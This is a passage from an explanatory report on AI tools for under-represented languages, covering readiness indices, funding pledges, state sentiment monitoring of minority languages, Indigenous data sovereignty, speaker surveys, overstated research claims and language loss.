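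The experts ranked audio last of ten AI resources, so the index gives little credit to a language that has a large archive of recordings but few written texts. Only one of the 28 experts in the first survey worked in Africa, and five were doctoral students at one university in Munich. A panel in Nairobi or Kano might have ranked audio higher.

Many of the social figures are also approximate. The index places each language at a single point on the map and uses figures for the surrounding region or country. A region with no figure gets the average of the country's other regions, and a country with no data gets the value of a similarly developed country. A poor minority in a rich region will therefore look better prepared than it is.

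Occhini and colleagues support the index by showing that its main components predict how many models a language has. Having a Bible translation was the strongest single predictor in one of their analyses. But the number of models reflects which languages developers have already chosen to work on, which is the pattern the index is supposed to help correct. Finding that projects in high-scoring languages succeed more often than projects in low-scoring ones would be better evidence, but it will take some years to collect.

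They also say that a high readiness score does not mean the speakers want the technology, and that only talking to the community can establish whether they do. The index is most useful to a funder that has already decided to help and wants to know where existing text, phones and universities would make its money go furthest. The demand-weighted score by Blasi and colleagues, by contrast, shows where the most people are badly served, however hard it would be to help them.

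### Who pays

The largest recent announcement came from the Gates Foundation in September 2026. *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) reports that 60 organisations have committed to a shared goal, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation as well as Masakhane, AI4Bharat and the World Bank. The full text, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, states the goal that within five years, 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages will be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice". The signatories will work on open data, benchmarks, usable tools and safe deployment.

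The commitment is a pledge that names no sums. The signatories plan to work out its governance over the coming year. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that a secretariat will track what each signatory promises and that the foundation may press partners to fill gaps. The week before, the foundation had promised $1 billion for AI in health, education and farming, but that money is not a budget for language data. CODI, a coalition that signed the commitment, said the commitment's scale would matter only if the signatories followed through.

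The goal is also vague about quality. An Anthropic executive told Pollard that Anthropic's products "lag in many African languages in particular". But a company could still argue that Yoruba speakers can use AI now, because a strong model already does almost as well on a translated exam in Yoruba as in English. Unless the promised benchmarks define what being able to use a tool means, the signatories could claim to have reached 3.4 billion people by adding languages to a list.

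Other programmes have already produced data:

| Programme | Main funders | Published sum | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriSenti | Lacuna Fund (part) | None | 112,515 labelled tweets, released |
| African Next Voices | Gates Foundation | $2.2 million | About 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages |
| IndicVoices | Indian government and philanthropists | None | 7,348 hours of speech released in 2024 |
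| Project Vaani | Google | None | Over 14,000 hours released by mid-2024, of 150,000 planned |
| Chichewa project, Malawi | Gates Foundation, through the World Bank | None | Material collected, no release announced |
| Joint commitment | Each signatory | None | A pledge |

African Next Voices recorded people in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and the BBC reported its budget and results in 2025. If the grant covered all the work, an hour of speech cost about $240. AfriSenti is the only programme in the table that produced sentiment labels. Data from the others can improve how well a model handles a language in general, but someone must still label a test set for sentiment.

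The World Bank chose Malawi for its first local-language AI project, according to Nation Online's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project* (2026). The project aims to enable AI models to understand and use Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language. In June 2026, a World Bank manager said the team had collected material from radio stations, media companies and government information services, according to Nyasa Times' *Malawi Set for AI Breakthrough* (2026). Nation Online's publisher is one of the contributors.

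News and government notices are a sensible place to start because they already exist in quantity, but they are less likely to contain the everyday expressions that models can mistranslate. In a Gates Foundation example quoted by Pollard, a pregnant woman in Malawi says that her water has broken, and a model might translate this as her having "thrown away water". A model trained only on newspapers could easily make that mistake. Radio phone-in programmes might help, if the collection includes them.

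Governments can keep paying after a grant would have ended. India's Bhashini programme, which began in 2022, aims to provide translation and speech technology in the country's 22 officially recognised languages, and it helped fund IndicVoices. This aim leaves out several hundred other Indian languages. Project Vaani records some of them because it collects speech by district instead of from an official list.

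The European Union is contributing €20.6 million of the €37.4 million budget for OpenEuroLLM, a project that began in 2025 to build open language models for the EU's official languages and several others. Any labelled data it produces will be a by-product. Occhini and colleagues attribute the unusually large number of models for Finnish and the Saami languages to the EU's long support for minority languages.

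A country's wealth alone does not get models built for its languages. Occhini and colleagues found at least one model for 14.7% of Nigeria's languages, compared with 14% in the United States and 6.8% in Australia. Both rich countries could easily afford to record and label data in their Indigenous languages. But these languages have small communities that offer companies few customers, and large international programmes that measure success by the number of people reached have little reason to start with a language of 500 speakers.

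## Whether being included benefits speakers

The pledge that 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages will be able to use AI in their own language assumes that this would benefit them. In her 2024 ACL presidential address, the linguist Emily Bender urged researchers to ask who might be harmed "by being excluded -- or included". Critics of wider coverage argue that governments can use the tools to watch minorities, that developers take data without permission, that many speakers want something different, and that researchers promise more than their work can deliver.

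### Governments reading minority opinion

A program that recognises complaints about a hotel can also recognise complaints about a government. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how the Chinese state is developing such programs for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek, handled these languages poorly because relatively few of China's 1.4 billion people speak them. Censorship systems built on Chinese-language models therefore couldn't filter posts in these languages. This neglect gave speakers some freedom, much as weak moderation did for some who posted in Quechua.

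In 2023, China's Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds language models for the four languages. Its website lists "internet public-opinion monitoring and sentiment-analysis technology" as a research priority. The laboratory collects posts, including pictures and videos, and plans a platform that would find topics, follow trends, analyse sentiment and give early warnings. It says the work is needed to maintain "national stability and ethnic unity". Another centre at the university has received grants to track topics across Tibetan and Chinese posts.

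The laboratory's aims are well documented, since the quotations come from its own website, but its progress is less clear. Ryan and colleagues say that the government is "in some cases already testing" this kind of analysis, but their case studies describe goals, funding and research. They don't report any tool's accuracy or identify anyone punished because of one. They call their evidence "necessarily partial", which is understandable given how little China discloses. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for their report.

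The evidence for use abroad is weaker still. The laboratory says it also serves the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme, and intends to analyse posts from the countries involved. An interviewee in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) says China is already expanding its minority-language monitoring throughout those countries. Ryan and colleagues document the intention but no working system there.

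Poor accuracy would not make such a tool harmless. Suppose that police want to find 1,000 critical posts among a million:

| | Weak program | Strong program |
|---|---|---|
| Critical posts flagged | 600 | 900 |
| Other posts flagged | 49,950 (5%) | 4,995 (0.5%) |
| Total flagged | 50,550 | 5,895 |
| Critical posts found by checking up to 6,000 flags | about 71 | 900 |

The weak program flags ten times as many harmless posts as the strong one. Such errors can lead to arrest, as when Israeli police arrested a man over a mistranslated "good morning". But the strong program makes it practical to pursue everyone it flags, so better technology puts critics at greater risk even as it protects people who have said nothing critical.

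The same technology can also help speakers. A Chinese government bureau developed speech translation for seven minority languages in 2019 and 2020, and in 2025 DeepSeek launched a government service platform in the border city of Khorgos that responds in Uyghur and Kazakh. These services may well make it easier for people who speak little Chinese to deal with officials. But speakers have no say in whether the state uses its language models for translation or for monitoring.

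Foreign researchers could refuse to publish Uyghur data, but this would probably not delay China much, because the laboratory already shares data with six regional universities. Refusal may work better against a government with less money and expertise, which is an argument for AfriSenti's ban on unapproved government use.

### Who owns the data

OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. That audio included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language (Chandran, 2023, *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*). In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) called a single model for many languages "ground-breaking". But in a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they also asked where its developers had got Indigenous data and who had given them the right to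 build and release something derived from it.

Their complaint is mainly about permission. Māori made up only 0.2% of Whisper's training audio, and OpenAI released the model openly, so it would be hard to tell how much anyone has earned from those recordings. But other companies can build paid products on an open model, and the people whose voices helped train it have no claim on the income.

Bird (2020), in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, finds a similar attitude among researchers. In one example, a speech scientist asked a linguist for recordings of a language and their translations, but did not want the linguist's dictionary or transcriptions and had no need to talk to its speakers. Bird argues that treating a language as raw material sidelines the people with authority over it and can repeat the treatment that endangered it.

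Mahelona and Leoni work for Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that tribes in New Zealand's far north set up more than 30 years ago. It gathers data with speakers' consent. More than 2,500 people signed up to read phrases aloud and provided over 300 hours of speech in ten days, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. That equals more than a fifth of the amount of Māori audio used to train Whisper. Asking for consent therefore need not be slow, at least for an organisation that speakers already trust.

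Te Hiku Media shares its tools under a *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence. According to Kukutai (2024) in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, users must sign a binding agreement not to use the tools for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building Māori text collections. Te Hiku does not make everything public because, according to its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, most Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from open tools, while others can exploit those tools.

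Community control can also improve the product. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, describe how Te Hiku cut its word error rate from 27% to 10%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. One new version of the model had a lower error rate but could no longer handle the far north's pronunciation of "wh" as "h", so it wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which makes no sense in context. A developer who looked only at the average error rate would probably have released the model, but Te Hiku's language specialists held it back until the engineers had fixed the problem.

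The licence binds only the people who sign it, so it can't stop a company from collecting Māori audio elsewhere on the web. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Māori writers also disagree about what a good licence would look like. Taiuru argues that discussions of the subject have relied too much on European ideas of ownership, and proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's.

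Restricting access to data can also reduce the outside help a community gets in building tools. Because AfriSenti was free for research, 44 teams could build sentiment systems with it. Its creators would never have had time to build most of those systems themselves. Te Hiku can do without that help more easily because it has its own engineers and an archive going back to 1990. A community with neither may have to choose between sharing its data and having no tools.

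Some data would be of little use to outsiders. In *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024), Bird describes recording eight guided tours of an Aboriginal settlement of about 50 people in northern Australia. The guides were paid, and the recordings, which total less than two hours, stayed in the community. They make sense only to someone standing at the places described, and are deliberately incomplete so that newcomers have to ask the residents for more. Nobody could train a sentiment classifier on them, but the residents enjoyed making them, whereas some had avoided Bird's earlier projects.

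### What speakers ask for

*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages about which tools they would find useful.

| Tool | Share who would find it useful |
|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands the dialect | 71% |
| Transcription of spoken dialect into Standard German | 61% |
| Transcription into written dialect | 58% |
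| Translation of written dialect into Standard German | 52% |
| Chatbot that understands the dialect | 52% |
| Voice assistant that answers in the dialect | 48% |
| Search engine that accepts the dialect | 43% |
| Chatbot that answers in the dialect | 34% |
| Spelling or grammar checker | 25% |

Respondents preferred tools that understand speech over tools that produce dialect. Most (59%) opposed spellcheckers, and some said they wanted their writing to reflect exactly how people speak where they live. Most (65%) also did not want a standard spelling, which developers often treat as a necessary first step.

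Blaschke and colleagues found their respondents through social media, mailing lists and heritage societies, so the sample was not representative. About a third were active in preserving their dialect, but excluding them barely changed the order of preference. Most dialect speakers also know Standard German, so they can manage without these tools more easily than someone who speaks only Quechua.

Other surveys summarised by Blaschke and colleagues show that preferences differ between communities. Speech tools were also the most popular in a survey of 37 speakers of creole languages, and people fluent in the local prestige language were less interested in creole tools. But among speakers of Karelian (156 people), Breton (202), Basque (427) and Sardinian (516), more people wanted spellcheckers and machine translation than did not. Surveys of 144 speakers of Mauritian Creole and 1,224 speakers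 of Alsatian had similar results.

The usual customers for sentiment analysis are companies, researchers and public agencies. Speakers benefit indirectly, if at all, for example when a health ministry notices their worries about a vaccine. Blaschke and colleagues surveyed dialect speakers but did not ask about sentiment analysis, so their survey can't show whether those speakers want it.

Many people also choose a larger language when they use chatbots. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) studied 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where people commonly use Dutch, English, Spanish and a creole called Papiamentu or Papiamento. Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot. English dominated both, but the share of messages in Spanish or the creole was higher when students discussed local food and culture (24%) than when they discussed university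 life (15%). The students did not report feeling less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person.

This suggests that people want a chatbot to switch languages when they do, rather than keep to their home language. But the participants were students, and English is a major language of university teaching on the islands. Their choices may also reflect what they expected to work. Bush and colleagues cite an earlier study in which multilingual people avoided languages they thought a system couldn't handle.

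Poor quality can't fully explain the preference for English, though. In the Hindi group of *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people ask chatbots whether they are AI, 86% of participants gave Hindi as their main language but only 13% used AI mainly in Hindi. For Spanish, the figures were 85% and 64%. The best models do almost as well on translated exams in Hindi as in English, so schooling, work and habit probably matter too. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) reports that 52% of Italian chatbot users also use English, often for work, with Italian for personal matters.

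*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compares the language of chatbot conversations with estimates of how many people in each country know English. In Africa and Asia, users wrote mainly in English more often than those estimates suggest. Early users were probably better educated than their neighbours, so their preference for English is weak evidence of what people who had not yet started using AI would prefer.

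Bird (2024) argues that developers should concentrate on about 500 languages that have schools and a standard written form, including their regional varieties. Speakers of the other 6,500 or so generally use one of these "contact languages" with outsiders, and use their own to ask an elder a question or tell a story. Speech recognition and translation would therefore be more useful to them in the contact language.

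This is a good argument against building a search engine that nobody would use, but a less convincing one against building moderation tools. A woman who receives threats in Quechua needs someone to understand them, even if she would rather use Spanish for everything else online. Not everyone has a second language to fall back on, either. Occhini and colleagues cite a UNESCO estimate that 40% of people lack access to education in a language they speak or understand.

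### What researchers promise

*Beyond Good Intentions* (Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla, 2026) examines the promised outcomes of 100 papers on multilingual NLP and low-resource languages. Its criticism comes from inside the field, as Ousidhoum helped create BRIGHTER, a collection of emotion datasets.

They took passages from each paper's introduction, or its abstract if necessary, and labelled the goals, the proposed means and the evidence. For example, if a paper said a new dataset for recognising names would help a particular community, and cited only earlier NLP research as support, its labels would be "serving communities", "NLP applications" and "prior NLP work". They also labelled the kind of story each paper told about its benefits. A paper could have several labels of each type.

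| What the papers contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Goal of advancing knowledge | 98% |
| Goal of serving a particular community | 55% |
| Goal of reducing inequality | 48% |
| Concrete contribution linked to a defined outcome | 85% |
| Vague claim to serve a community | 14% |
| Technical answer to a social or political problem | 14% |
| Claim to save a language or contribute to decolonisation | 11% |

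Ousidhoum and colleagues found that 42% of the papers relied on weak support, such as anecdotes, unproven threats, the researchers' own earlier work, or broad claims with little connection to the technical result. Seventy-six papers supported their claims with earlier NLP research, and only nine used polls or scientific articles from other fields.

The 85% figure makes the results look less damning, because most papers stated what they had built and what it was for. But a team can state a purpose without having achieved it. For example, it can explain exactly how a Hausa classifier would help a clinic before any clinic has tried it.

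These percentages do not apply to the whole field. Ousidhoum and colleagues started with well-known papers, followed citations and searched for words including "revival" and "decolonization", which were likely to turn up papers with grand claims. Two of the three authors did all the labelling and agreed more than 90% of the time. They had also developed the categories, so outsiders might judge the same evidence differently. The labelling was based only on abstracts and introductions, so it could have missed support given later in a paper.

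The categories also overlap. The label "knowledge production" was meant for work with no link to wider social outcomes, yet 99% of papers received it, including nearly all of those with a defined outcome. This is probably because different passages in the same paper received different labels.

In a smaller comparison, the researchers paired ten papers on multilingual or low-resource work with ten on the same tasks in English or Chinese. The multilingual and low-resource papers more often promised social benefits such as disaster relief or less ethnic tension, even when the main result was a test set. Twenty papers are too few to measure the difference, but it has a plausible explanation. Barkhordar and colleagues found that reviewers sometimes dismiss work on other languages as unimportant, so researchers may feel they have to promise more than a better F1 score.

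A dataset can be useful even if its creators exaggerate its social benefits; AfriSenti would be just as good for training a Hausa classifier if its creators had done so. But funders may treat the release of a dataset as the benefit itself and never check whether it improved anyone's life. Companies can mislead in a similar way by advertising support for languages that their models handle badly, which Occhini and colleagues call "representation washing".

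### Whether missing technology speeds language loss

Supporters of wider coverage often say that languages without technology will decline faster. Bird quotes a warning, from the invitation to a 2019 conference at UNESCO's headquarters, that languages without language technologies "will be less and less used". Occhini and colleagues also say that exclusion risks eroding linguistic heritage, but they studied how models are distributed across languages and did not test whether languages with fewer models lose speakers faster.

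If young people can use a voice assistant, do homework and look for a job only in English, they may have fewer occasions to use their parents' language and come to think of it as old-fashioned. In the German dialect survey, 54% said that more technology would make their dialect more attractive to younger people, and 31% said they would use it more themselves. These predictions come from people who cared enough about dialects to answer a survey, and may not come true.

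The historical evidence for other causes of language decline is much stronger. Māori declined rapidly between 1900 and 1950, long before people had computers, and Leoni and colleagues describe deliberate attempts to assimilate its speakers. In Australia, adults punished Aboriginal children for speaking their own languages. Bird writes that language loss is often a by-product of oppression, and cites UNESCO's emphasis on whether parents pass a language on to their children.

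A simple calculation shows how important this transmission is. If N people speak a language, families stay the same size and a share r of children in each generation learn it, the number of speakers after g generations is

N × r^g.

If each generation has 90% as many speakers as the one before, a language with 10,000 speakers will have 7,290 after three generations. At 50%, it will have only 1,250. An app that raised the rate from 50% to 55% would increase that to 1,664, which is a worthwhile gain, but the language would still lose five-sixths of its speakers. Persuading most parents to speak the language at home would achieve much more.

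Languages with better technological support aren't always healthier. Papiamentu has perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 speakers worldwide, including Papiamento speakers, and major translation systems added it only in 2024. Yet it is the main home language of 78.8% of people in Curaçao, where primary schools also teach in it. The Chinese state funds Uyghur and Tibetan language models, but according to Ryan and colleagues, its policies have reduced or eliminated teaching in minority languages. Cherokee has better digital support than Kalaallisut but is much more endangered.

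These examples show that a language can survive for a long time without much technology and decline despite having it. They don't rule out a smaller effect, or one that grows as people spend more time talking to AI. Comparing healthy and endangered languages wouldn't show whether technology helps, because governments that support a language tend to pay for both its schools and its software. A more informative study would follow similar communities that received new tools at different times and record, over several years, how often parents and children spoke the language together.

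There is also little evidence that recording a language helps to save it. Bird wrote in 2020 that there was "scant evidence" of a significant effect after 25 years of such work. But not every community aims to revive fluent everyday speech. In an Australian survey that Bird cites, most people were more interested in strengthening their connection with their language and culture than in becoming proficient. A pronunciation app could help with that even if the number of fluent speakers never rose.
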